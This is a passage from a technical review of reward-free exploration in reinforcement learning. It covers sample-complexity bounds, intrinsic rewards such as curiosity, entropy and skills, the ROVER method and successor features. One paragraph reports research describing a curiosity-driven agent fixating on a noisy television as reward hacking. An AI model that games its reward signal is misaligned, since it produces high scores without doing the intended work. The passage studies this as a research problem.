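With listed states, hiding the reward multiplied the number of episodes by $S$. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, show that linear MDPs have no such penalty in $d$. Their algorithm prepares for any linear reward in about

$$\frac{d^2H^5}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{d^{9/2}H^6}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, and they prove that even an agent that knows the reward from the start needs at least on the order of $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case.

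Linear MDPs show no penalty for not knowing the reward because learning with a known reward is already harder in them than with listed states. For example, 100 listed states with 4 actions make a linear MDP with $d = 400$. Ignoring the horizon and the accuracy, the worst-case amount of interaction for listed states is $SA = 400$ with a known reward and $S^2A = 40{,}000$ without one. For linear MDPs of that dimension, it is $d^2 = 160{,}000$ in both cases. Listed states are an unusually easy kind of linear MDP, in which knowing the reward helps a great deal.

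The lower bound comes from a bandit whose actions are the unit vectors $\phi$ in $d$-dimensional space. An action succeeds with probability $1/2 + \theta^\top\phi$, where each coordinate of the hidden vector $\theta$ is $+c$ or $-c$. To choose well, the agent has to learn the sign of most coordinates. Choosing well adds about $c\sqrt{d}$ to the expected reward, so the problem is hard when $c$ is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. However the agent divides an action among the coordinates, one try yields only about $c^2 = \varepsilon^2/d$ units of information. The agent needs about one unit for each of the $d$ signs, which takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries. Wagenmaker and colleagues then embed this bandit in a linear MDP with known rewards, where the agent still has to learn where its actions lead.

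The algorithm explores one step of the episode at a time to reach $d^2$ instead of the $d^3$ of Wang and colleagues. This makes the value estimates for the next step independent of the data for the current one, which reduces the errors. The algorithm also sorts feature directions into groups by how hard they are to reach. Each group is twice as hard to reach as the one before, but the agent can tolerate twice the uncertainty there because no policy will go there often. The agent therefore needs a quarter as many samples. Each sample takes twice as many episodes, so each harder group takes half as many episodes in total. Another method, from Yin and colleagues, has the same leading term and divides its exploration into only $H$ batches.

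The bounds don't fully support the claim in the paper's title. The leading terms of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $H^3$, which is 1,000 for a horizon of 10. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suspect both bounds can be improved. The upper bound also has a second term, which is larger than the leading term at ordinary accuracies. With 10 features, a horizon of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the leading term is 1 billion episodes and the second is over 300 billion, making the bound worse than the older guarantee. The leading term is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003.

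### Features that describe only the best values

Few designers can write down features that encode how a building works. A weaker assumption, *linear $Q^*$*, concerns only the optimal values. Let $Q_h^*(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acts optimally afterwards. The assumption is that

$$Q_h^*(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h$$

for some unknown $\theta_h$. Every linear MDP satisfies this, but the features no longer have to predict the next state.

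For deterministic environments that satisfy the assumption, Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent that knows the reward needs only polynomially many samples. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that doesn't know the reward needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even though the number of features is only polynomial in $H$.

The hard environment is a binary tree whose layout the agent knows. The agent starts at the root and chooses left or right at each step. The bottom of the tree has $2^{H-2}$ state-action pairs. One of them, picked at random, leads to a special room, and all the others lead to a dull one. The special room has two actions, and one of them, also picked at random, leads to where the main reward will later be.

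While it explores, the agent gets the same feedback from every route until it happens on the right one. For $H = 32$ there are about a billion routes, so in 43 million episodes the agent finds the special room with a probability of about 4%. If it hasn't found the room, its log contains nothing about the two actions inside. It can't tell from the reward function which of them is right either, so it has to guess. Overall, it succeeds with a probability of at most 52%.

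The features do not reveal which combination is right because Wang and colleagues give each combination in the tree a vector that is almost, but not exactly, at right angles to the others. A polynomial number of dimensions can hold exponentially many such vectors. Their small overlaps would slightly distort the optimal values, but small rewards along the way cancel the distortion, making the values exactly linear. This construction is impossible in a linear MDP, where the probability of entering the special room would have to be a linear function of the features that equals 1 for the right combination and 0 for the rest. Since any combination could be the right one, each would need its own dimension, which means about a billion features for $H = 32$.

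The theorem assumes that the agent can't interact with the environment once it has the reward. If it can, Wen and Van Roy's result applies, and polynomially many further episodes are enough to solve the task. But exploration beforehand, even if it is free, can't replace exploration after the reward is known unless the agent can run exponentially many episodes.

### Querying any state

A generative model removes the difficulty because the agent can query it at any state. In the tree, the agent can learn what the two actions in the special room do without finding the way there.

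The general method of Wang and colleagues for deterministic environments takes only $dH$ queries:

1. For each step, pick $d$ state-action pairs whose features form a basis, so that every other feature vector is a weighted sum of theirs. (If the features span fewer dimensions, fewer pairs are enough.)
2. Query the simulator for the next state after each of these pairs.
3. When the reward arrives, start at the last step and work backwards. For each pair in the basis, add its immediate reward to the best value of the state it leads to.
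4. Compute the value of every other pair as the same weighted sum of the basis values.

The last step is exact because the optimal values are linear. The agent therefore learns the value of the combination that leads to the special room even if it never queried that combination. With 100 features and a horizon of 32, it makes 3,200 queries.

### Asking a person after exploring

The methods so far assume that the reward arrives as a complete function, but in practice a person may have to judge individual actions. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, separate this feedback from exploration. Their agent first explores without a reward, guided by its uncertainty as in the method of Wang and colleagues, then asks a person whether selected actions from its log are good or bad.

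The person's answers may be wrong. Let $f^*(z)$ be the probability that the person calls the state-action pair $z$ good. Kong and Yang assume that $f^*(z)$ differs from 1/2 by more than a margin $\Delta$, and that the true reward is 1 when $f^*(z)$ is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. For a person who is right at least 80% of the time, the margin is 0.3.

For each step of the episode, the agent lists pairs from the log for the person to label. It builds the list one pair at a time, each time adding the pair on which models of the person's answers can disagree most while still nearly agreeing on the pairs already listed. This doesn't require any answers, so the person can label the whole list in one batch. The agent then fits a model to the labels, rounds its predictions to good or bad, and plans with the resulting reward and the existing log.

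The number of questions is at most about

$$\frac{H \dim^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\dim$ measures how complex the models of the person are. For linear models, it is proportional to the number of features. With $\dim = 10$, a horizon of 10 and a margin of 0.3, this comes to about 11,000 questions, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the person is right only 55% of the time, it is 36 times as many.

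The bound on the number of questions does not depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$ or the complexity of the transitions. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so the agent only has to determine whether the person's answer is above or below 1/2 to get the reward exactly right. Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the exploration but adds no questions. A new task needs a new list of questions but, apart from logarithmic factors, no further exploration. According to Kong and Yang, standard methods must observe at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rewards, times a factor that grows with the complexity of the transitions.

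If each reward takes up a person's time, exploring first saves most of the questions the agent would otherwise ask that person. Jin and colleagues' argument that the reward is not the bottleneck, because the agent sees it whenever it tries an action, doesn't hold in this case. In a small simulation with listed states and a margin of 0.05, Kong and Yang's agent came within 0.01 of the best policy after about 2,000 steps and 150 questions. For an accuracy of 0.02, it needed about 70 questions, while an agent that did not select its questions needed about 200.

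The guarantee for large environments requires non-negative features, as in the example of blended types, so that a reward learned from the log also holds outside it. The exploration bound grows with $d^5$ and with the square of the number of actions.

### Beyond linear features

*Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2023) extends reward-free exploration to much more general models, replacing the features with any class of functions that has a small *eluder dimension*. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which, for each pair, two functions in the class can nearly agree on all earlier pairs but differ on that one. The agent needs about $d^4H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ now measures the complexity of the class, and changes its policy only about $d^2H$ times. But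 the class must contain the expected next-step value of every possible value function, which is again a strong condition on the transitions.

*On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022) makes a weaker assumption called *completeness*, which means that planning one step backwards from a function in the class gives another function in the class. The agent explores as if every reward were zero, so any candidate value function that predicts a positive total reward must be wrong somewhere. The agent follows the most optimistic candidate and collects data that refute it. Once it has the real reward, it uses the same data to discard bad candidates for the actual task. The number of episodes is polynomial if a measure related to the eluder dimension is small. Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't assume that the agent can reach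 every direction of the feature space reasonably often, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently on large classes.

The same paper gives bounds for a designer who has many candidate feature maps and knows only that one of them is right. If the right one makes the transitions linear, as in a linear MDP, the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as long as there are few actions. If it satisfies only completeness, the number of episodes must grow either polynomially with the number of candidates or exponentially with the horizon. Neither a simulator nor knowing the reward helps in this second case.

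*Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (Chen, Mei and Bai, 2022) proposes a single criterion for all these cases, defined as a game. The agent chooses how to explore, an opponent picks the reward, the agent chooses its final policy, and then the opponent picks the transition probabilities. The opponent's score is the agent's loss minus a penalty for transitions that the exploration would have exposed. Upper and lower bounds based on this score show that it determines, up to some gaps, whether reward-free learning is feasible. In the tree, the opponent scores highly because it can hide the special room where the agent is unlikely to look.

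More recent results show that the difficulty can also increase gradually. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state and action, as measured by a *kernel*, a function that says how similar two inputs are. For a common family of kernels with smoothness $\nu$ and $d$ input dimensions, their agent needs about

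$$H\left(\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2 + d/\nu}$$

samples. With $\nu = 2.5$, halving the error takes about 7 times as many samples for 2 inputs and about 1,000 times as many for 20. A known lower bound for bandits has the same exponent of $1/\varepsilon$, so no method can avoid this in general. An agent that works directly from camera pixels would have thousands of inputs.

A simulator that answers queries about any state reduces the interaction needed here by only a factor of $H$. Without one, the agent runs a separate episode for each step it wants to learn about and keeps only the last transition. The difference from the tree again depends on whether the assumption applies to the transitions. Steier considers the kernel case not fully resolved, because the effective number of dimensions depends on the data and may differ between exploration and planning.

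*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier reward-free methods compete with the best possible policy and rely on structure in the transitions, such as listed states or linearity. It instead restricts the policies, and studies which classes of policies let an agent find a near-optimal member in any environment. This approach would suit a designer who knows roughly how the robot should behave but not how the building works. The known guarantees for preparing an agent for any reward still require a model class that fits the transitions, and Wang and colleagues concede that suitable features may be hard to construct.

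## What an agent can aim for when it has no reward

An agent that learns from camera images with a neural network usually has neither useful visit counts nor features known to fit the transitions, but it still needs something to maximize before it is given a task. Designers therefore give it an *intrinsic reward*, a score that the agent computes from its own experience. This score may reward novelty, an even spread of visits, or a set of behaviors that are easy to tell apart.

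### Novelty and prediction error

An agent can train a model to predict what it will see next, and reward itself when the prediction is wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use the squared error

$$r_t = \big\| f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \big\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\phi$ turns an observation into a list of features, and $f$ is the model's prediction of the next features. With raw pixels in place of features, their agents did badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error.

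The reward shrinks as the model learns. Suppose the feature is a single number, the first prediction is off by 1, and each visit halves the error. If the reward is the squared error, it is 1 on the first visit, 0.25 on the second and about 0.001 on the sixth. This pushes the agent toward less familiar places. But it also means the agent is always learning to maximize a reward that is about to change, and once the model predicts everything well, no place offers more reward than any other.

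A curiosity reward based on prediction error never fades if the agent finds something it can't learn to predict. The usual example is a television showing static. If the screen has 200 pixels, each randomly black (0) or white (1), the best prediction is 1/2 for every pixel. Each pixel is then off by 1/2, so the distance between prediction and screen is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.07$ on the first visit and still 7.07 on the millionth. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents that received both a reward at the goal and a curiosity reward learned much more slowly with the television there, although some eventually reached the goal reliably. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as reward hacking, since watching the screen gives the agent a high reward but no useful information.

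Some designers learn the features by training a network to predict the agent's action from two successive observations. These *inverse dynamics* features tend to leave out whatever the agent can't influence, including TV static. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this approach fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then change the screen.

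Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead subtract the part of the error that training can't remove:

$$r = e(s,a) - b(s,a)$$

$e$ is the model's current error, and $b$ is a second network's estimate of the error that will remain once the model has finished learning. The second network learns from the error that remains after each update of the model. In front of static, both terms are about 7.07 and cancel. In a predictable place, $b$ falls towards zero and the agent is rewarded for whatever it has not yet learned. The second network learns quickly because it estimates a single number for each transition, whereas the model has to predict the whole next observation. Its estimate for static was within 5% of the correct value after 400 of 35,000 steps.

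They tested this on a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell in one half has a fixed image of 200 black and white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows random noise. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border, and its score is the model's final error on the predictable half. The comparison includes *random network distillation* (RND), introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018). An RND agent trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights, and rewards itself where the imitation is poor, which is mostly where the input is unfamiliar.

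| Intrinsic reward | Final error on predictable cells |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Few earlier visits | 5.59 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error minus learned estimate | 1.86 |

The agent that sought prediction error spent nearly all its time in front of static. A model that predicted gray for every pixel would score 7.07, so the agent learned nothing about the predictable half. Random moves did well partly because the grid has no walls or doorways to slow an agent.

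### Visiting states evenly

A designer can also choose a goal that does not change as the agent learns. Hazan and colleagues ask for a policy whose occupancy has the highest possible *entropy*,

$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\log d_\pi(s)$$

which is largest when the agent spends equal time in every state. No fixed reward function expresses this goal, because the value of one more visit to a state depends on how the agent divides its time overall. Hazan and colleagues therefore use a sequence of rewards and build up a mixture of policies:

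1. Estimate the occupancy $d$ of the current mixture.
2. Give each state the reward $-\log d(s)$, which is the slope of the entropy up to a constant. (A small number added inside the logarithm keeps the reward finite for unvisited states.)
3. Compute the best policy for this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight, and repeat.

At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it throughout.

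Suppose an agent can go to any of three rooms and stay there, and its current mixture of policies spends 80%, 15% and 5% of the time in them. If the reward for each room is the negative natural log of its share, the rewards are 0.22, 1.90 and 3.00, so the next policy goes to the third room. Adding that policy to the mixture with a weight of 0.1 changes the shares to 72%, 13.5% and 14.5%, and raises the entropy from 0.61 to 0.79, out of a maximum of 1.10. The second room now has the smallest share, so it has the highest reward in the next round.

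High entropy does not guarantee that the agent visits every state. With 100 states, the maximum entropy is $\log 100 = 4.61$. An agent that never enters nine of them and divides its time equally among the rest reaches $\log 91 = 4.51$, which is within 0.1 of the maximum, but it would be unprepared for a task in any of those nine states.

This is also why Jin and colleagues' estimate for maximum-entropy exploration contains the fifth power of $S$. They analyze a stricter variant of the objective, the average of $\log d(s)$ over all states. Maximizing it, like maximizing Ridel and Cohen's criterion, leaves out no reachable state. But a single neglected state affects only one of the $S$ terms, so the agent has to get within about $1/S$ of the maximum to guarantee coverage. Hazan and colleagues' method needs a number of trajectories that grows as $S^2A/\varepsilon^3$, which becomes $S^5A$ when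 $\varepsilon = 1/S$. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40 billion trajectories, not counting constants and the horizon. Jin and colleagues show that this many are enough and say that a sharper analysis might lower the number.

Later algorithms are faster. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, treat the problem as a game in which a forecaster predicts where the agent will go, and the agent earns $\log(1/p)$ for a visit to which the forecaster gave probability $p$. The forecaster uses the frequencies of past visits, so each round takes only one trajectory. A refined version needs about

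$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^8S^4A}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, where $H$ is again the horizon. The first term grows with $S$, whereas preparing for any reward takes $S^2$, and Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that maximizing entropy is strictly easier. One reason must be that it asks for less, as the nine unvisited states show. The second term also makes the advantage theoretical for now. With 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10, it is the larger of the two unless $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-12}$.

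Visit counts are of little use to an agent that sees images. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, estimate how crowded the surroundings of a state are from the distance to its nearest neighbors. In their method, APT, the reward is

$$r(s) = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big\| f(s) - f(s_j) \big\|^{n}\Big)$$

where $f$ is a network that turns an image into $n$ numbers, and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the $k$ most similar states in a sample of past experience. With two features, a state whose neighbors are all 0.1 away earns 0.01, and one whose neighbors are all 3 away earns 2.3. Distances between raw images would mean little, so Liu and Abbeel train $f$ to place two shifted and recolored copies of the same image close together and different images far apart.

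### Skills that are easy to tell apart

An agent can also learn a set of policies, called *skills*, that lead to different places. At the start of an episode it draws a label $z$ at random and then follows the policy for that label. The skills are distinct if somebody who sees only the states can guess the label, which *mutual information* measures:

$$I(s;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid s) = H(z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s)\big]$$

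$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H(z \mid s)$ is what remains after seeing a state. If the designer fixes the distribution of labels, $H(z)$ is a constant. The agent doesn't know the true probability $p(z \mid s)$ that a visitor to state $s$ is following skill $z$, so it trains a classifier $q(z \mid s)$ to estimate it. The error this introduces has a known sign:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

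The right-hand side is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Therefore

$$I(s;z) \ge H(z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s)\big]$$

The agent can raise this lower bound by using $\log q(z \mid s)$ as its reward in each state it visits. A more accurate classifier $q$ tightens the bound, and behavior that differs more across values of $z$ raises it.

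Suppose the robot in the two rooms learns two equally likely skills. If it usually waits in the far corner when using one and at the start when using the other, the classifier may assign 95% probability to the correct label in either place, giving a reward of $\log 0.95 = -0.05$. In the doorway, which the robot might pass through with either skill, the reward is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. But the robot can do just as well without leaving the left room, by waiting at the start with one skill and two cells away with the other. Liu and Abbeel make this criticism of methods based on $\log q(z \mid s)$, which contain no explicit exploration. We can also write mutual information as $H(s) - H(s \mid z)$, which includes the entropy of the states. But agents trained on estimates of this form still receive more reward in familiar states than in new ones, according to work by Campos and others that Liu and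 Abbeel cite.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, work out which skills the agent would have if it did find the set with the highest possible mutual information. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and treat each policy's occupancy as a point with $S$ coordinates. The reachable points form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides. A policy's value is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so for every reward at least one of the best policies lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward.

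Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each skill's occupancy and the average occupancy of all the skills. Maximizing it places the skills at corners of the set of achievable occupancies, so every skill is optimal for some reward, but some rewards may have no optimal policy among the skills. At the maximum, all the skills in use must be equally far from the average occupancy. With $S$ states, that average has $S-1$ free coordinates, the common distance is one more unknown, and each skill adds one equation. There can therefore be at most $S$ different skills, unless the corners line up in a special way. An agent with more skill labels than this learns duplicates. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with three states in which maximizing mutual information produces only two different skills.

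The number of corners can be as high as $A^S$. If moves never fail, the two-room building has at least 225, one for each shortest route to the charging point. A large reward at the charging point and a tiny one along one of these routes make that route the only optimal one. The building has only 51 states, so an agent with no more skills than states can't have an optimal skill ready for every task.

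The skills may still be a good place to start learning. Eysenbach and colleagues suppose that an agent begins with occupancy $\rho$, somebody chooses the worst possible reward for it, and the agent moves to a new occupancy $\rho'$ at a total cost of

$$\text{regret}(\rho') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho' \,\|\, \rho)$$

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills, which the agent gets by choosing a skill at random. However, the second term assumes that the agent can directly adjust how often it visits each state, whereas a real agent changes the parameters of a policy and has to find out how that affects its visits. They call this model of learning idealized and say that making the adjustment would probably take further exploration.

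### Finding states and staying able to reach them

An agent may visit every room while it trains and still end up with a policy that stays in one of them. Pratticò and colleagues saw this in a building where narrow corridors connect a central room to the rooms around it. RND, APT and several other methods reached different parts of the building during training, but sample runs of their policies at any one time often stayed in a single region.

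They trace this to rewards that change over time. In RND, the policy is rewarded for visiting a room until the network has learned it, and then the policy moves on. The network may later forget the room, which makes visiting it rewarding again. Methods that seek rarely visited states have a similar problem, because the set of such states changes with the data. Methods that learn skills aren't designed to visit states evenly. A policy that keeps changing where it goes does little harm if the agent can later relabel its logged data with the reward, but an agent that has to find the reward itself needs a policy that still goes everywhere.

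Their method, ROVER, minimizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x,y} k(x,y)\, d_\pi(x)\, d_\pi(y)$$

where $k(x,y)$ is the similarity of two states. With listed states, $k$ is 1 if $x$ and $y$ are the same and 0 otherwise, so $J$ is the probability that two random draws from the occupancy give the same state. For the three rooms with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, that is 0.665, and for equal shares it is 1/3. Minimizing $J$ therefore has the same aim as maximizing entropy, but $J$ is easier to compute from a learned model.

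In each round, the agent collects transitions with its current policy and adds them to its data. It trains a network to turn observations into features and fits a linear model of how each action changes those features. This model gives a formula for the discounted occupancy of any policy, including ones the agent has never tried. The agent then starts from a uniformly random policy and uses the formula to improve it step by step. Since the objective covers the whole occupancy, the agent can't lower the objective much by abandoning one room for another.

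The linear model predicts that the agent's future occupancy will be almost zero after actions unlike any in the data. Such an occupancy adds almost nothing to $J$, so unknown territory looks like the best possible destination. When Pratticò and colleagues fitted the model only to the latest batch of data, the policy went back and forth between the first few rooms, because each room it left soon became unknown again.

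The remedy is a *sink state*, an imaginary state that receives whatever part of the prediction the data do not support. If $m$ is the share of occupancy that ends up there, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) + w^2 m^2$$

where the designer chooses $w$. Suppose the agent knows three rooms, and consider a policy that puts 40% of its occupancy into unknown territory and 20% into each room. Without the sink, its score is 0.12, far better than the 0.33 for visiting only the three rooms equally, and a policy that went entirely into the unknown would score zero. With $w = 1$, the same policy scores 0.28, and the best choice is to treat the unknown like a fourth room and give it a quarter of the occupancy, for a score of 0.25. A larger $w$ makes the agent more cautious.

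In buildings with several rooms and in a maze, ROVER covered every state in fewer steps than the other methods. Its trained policy could then cover them again in about a tenth as many steps. Pratticò and colleagues also found that learning a policy that visits 95% of the states within 20 episodes took 2,800 steps in a building with 43 states and 10,800 in one with 153, or roughly 70 steps per state in both. These figures don't conflict with the billions of episodes in the worst-case bounds, because visiting a state is a much weaker requirement than knowing its transition probabilities well enough to plan for any reward.

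They then tried a ball in a U-shaped maze, with continuous positions and speeds. After 250,000 steps of training, they counted what percentage of the maze's cells the final policy visited in 50 runs:

| Method | Aim | From pixels | From position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | None | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| MAXENT (Hazan and colleagues) | Entropy of occupancy | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| RND | Novelty | 23.6 | 47.7 |
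| SMM | A chosen distribution of visits | 25.2 | 60.1 |
| APT | Distance to nearest neighbors | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| CIC | Distinct skills | 20.5 | 82.0 |
| ROVER | Low similarity between visited states | 81.3 | 83.2 |

ROVER did best in this maze, but random moves beat nearly all the other methods. ROVER beat random moves by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the results for random moves have a standard deviation of 12 points. The maze is therefore too easy to show how much ROVER helps.

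Starting from ROVER's policy sped up later learning, especially for distant goals, when the reward was a penalty for every step until the agent reached the goal. With listed states, it gave no significant advantage when the reward at every step reflected the agent's distance from the goal. In a five-room building, an offline learner called CQL reached the goal in the farthest room in 26 steps when trained on ROVER's log, but did not reach it within the 300-step limit when trained on logs from five other exploration methods. Another offline learner did better on the most distant goals with CIC's log than with ROVER's.

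All of these buildings are small, and Pratticò and colleagues designed most of them to expose this failure. They present the results as a diagnosis rather than a benchmark, and say that larger problems will need better representations and more efficient computation.

### How features favor some tasks over others

These aims don't prepare an agent equally well for all tasks, even though none of them refers to a task. They depend on which states count as different, and the designer largely decides that.

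This is true even when we can list the states. The right room has 25 of the robot's 51 cells, so visiting every state equally means spending 49% of the time there. If the map divided each of those 25 cells into four, the right room would have 100 of 126 states, and the robot would spend 79% of its time there. The building would be the same, but the robot would collect less than half as much data for a later task in the left room.

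Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem about the best starting point comes closest to a proof of neutrality, since it allows for the worst reward anyone could choose, but it has this problem too. If an agent can go straight to any state and stay there, the best starting point is to visit all states equally, and dividing the cells changes that starting point in the same way.

With images, the features determine how finely the agent distinguishes between states. This made a large difference in Bhaskara and Wang's grid, where RND did slightly better than random moves when its input was the agent's position and almost as badly as possible when its input was the pixels. APT's network learns to ignore small changes in color, so an APT agent has little reason to seek out differences that matter only for a task about color. Burda and colleagues warn in their large-scale study that inverse dynamics features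 can leave out things the agent can't immediately affect, but a robot that later has to watch for visitors would need that information. For skills, the classifier's input determines what the agent learns to vary. If the input is only positions, the agent learns to go to different places, and if it is only the angles of a robot's joints, the agent learns different poses.

The U-shaped maze experiment with ROVER involved an explicit choice of this kind. When ROVER received positions and speeds, its measure of similarity used only position, so passing through a cell slowly counted the same as passing through it fast. This suits tasks about reaching a place but is less useful if a later task requires the ball to move at a particular speed. The percentages in the table also count only positions, so they don't measure how well ROVER prepares for such a task.

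Curiosity prepares an agent better for some tasks than for others, but results from video games can obscure this. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with prediction error as the only reward. The agents outscored random play in 75% of the games when they used inverse dynamics features, and in 70% when they used features from a random network. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players through a series of new situations, so seeking novelty also earns points. Dying usually returns the player to a familiar opening scene, which gives a curious agent a reason to stay alive. But in a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents scored less than random play. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. This training would prepare an agent well for a task that rewards keeping the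 ball in play, but not for one that rewards winning the point.

A designer who has some idea of the later tasks can choose features that suit them. The second premise, that a feasible amount of exploration covers the right things, then depends on a guess about those tasks that the designer has to make before exploration begins. For the robot in the two rooms, position is a sensible feature if the tasks will be deliveries, but a poor one if somebody may later ask which lamps have burned out.

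## Using unrewarded experience once a reward appears

Exploration before a task is useful only if it speeds up learning afterwards. The third premise is that a pre-trained agent needs far fewer rewarded steps than one without pre-training ($N$ is far below $N_0$). Whether this holds depends on what the agent keeps from its exploration and how it finds out about the reward.

### What an agent can keep

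The simplest thing to keep is the log of transitions. When a reward function arrives, the agent adds to each transition the reward it would have earned, which is known as *relabelling*. It then learns from the log as if it had collected the data for this task. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022) describes this as three steps, collect, relabel and learn, and combines nine exploration methods with five learning algorithms. The same log can serve many tasks, and *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relabels its data with every task in its test sets. But the agent has to learn a new policy for each task offline, so if it overestimates an action that rarely appears in the log, it can't try the action to correct the estimate.

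An agent can also train a model on the log to predict what each action leads to, and then plan with the model. The methods for listed states do this when they estimate transition probabilities and run dynamic programming. With images, the model predicts features of what the agent will see, and a planner searches for actions with a good predicted outcome. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compares such planning with methods that learn policies directly from the log. Learning policies directly worked best with plenty of high-quality data. Planning needed less data and was better at joining parts of different trajectories into a new route and at coping with unfamiliar layouts.

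A third option is to keep a policy and continue training it once rewards appear. Finally, an agent can store predictions of what its policies will encounter, in a form it can quickly turn into values for a new reward.

| What the agent keeps | What it needs in the task phase | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stored transitions | A reward for each of them | Learning a policy offline |
| A model | A reward for each predicted outcome | Planning |
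| A policy | Rewards observed while acting | Further trial and error |
| Successor features | Enough rewards to fit a few weights | Very little |

If someone supplies the reward function as a formula, an agent with a log of past experience, a model or successor features needs no rewarded steps. These options then differ only in how much computation remains and how good the resulting policy is. The number of rewarded steps matters when the agent has to observe the rewards itself.

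### When the agent has to find the reward

Relabelling fails if the charging point could be in any cell and the robot finds it only by arriving there. Pratticò and colleagues raise this objection and consider the situation normal in tasks with sparse rewards, particularly for agents that face a series of tasks. Their method ROVER therefore produces a policy that still goes everywhere. Fitting weights to observed rewards has the same problem, because if every observed reward is zero, the fitted weights are zero too, and all actions look equally good.

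However, this objection to relabelling mostly disappears once the agent has found the reward. After the robot reaches the charging point, it can mark every stored arrival in that cell as rewarded and compute the best route from anywhere in the building. Relabelling is harder with camera images, because the robot also has to recognize which stored images show the same goal. A robot with a map can also search efficiently. If its wheels never slip, it can tour all 51 cells in about 50 moves, so it would find the charging point in roughly one episode. An agent with a hidden goal could therefore use both a good exploring policy to find the reward and a good log to work out routes to it afterwards.

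### Successor features

To evaluate a policy for a new task without running it, an agent needs to separate what the policy leads to from what the task rewards. In the background section, occupancies did this for listed states. Successor features do it with $d$ numbers, however many states there are. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each transition has a list of features $\phi$ and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

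$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The weights $w$ define the task. Now let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_1^\top w + \gamma\,\phi_2^\top w + \dots\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_1 + \gamma\,\phi_2 + \dots\big]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

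The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the *successor features*, the expected discounted sum of each feature under the policy. It does not depend on the task, so the agent can learn it before there is one. It also satisfies the same kind of equation as an ordinary value,

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

which means that any algorithm for estimating values can learn it, with the features in place of rewards. If there is one feature for each state, this is the successor representation that Menezes and colleagues used to model rats.

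In the task phase, the agent estimates $w$ by linear regression on the rewards it observes, then multiplies. With several stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, it could evaluate all of them and follow the best. *Generalized policy improvement* does better by making the choice again in every state:

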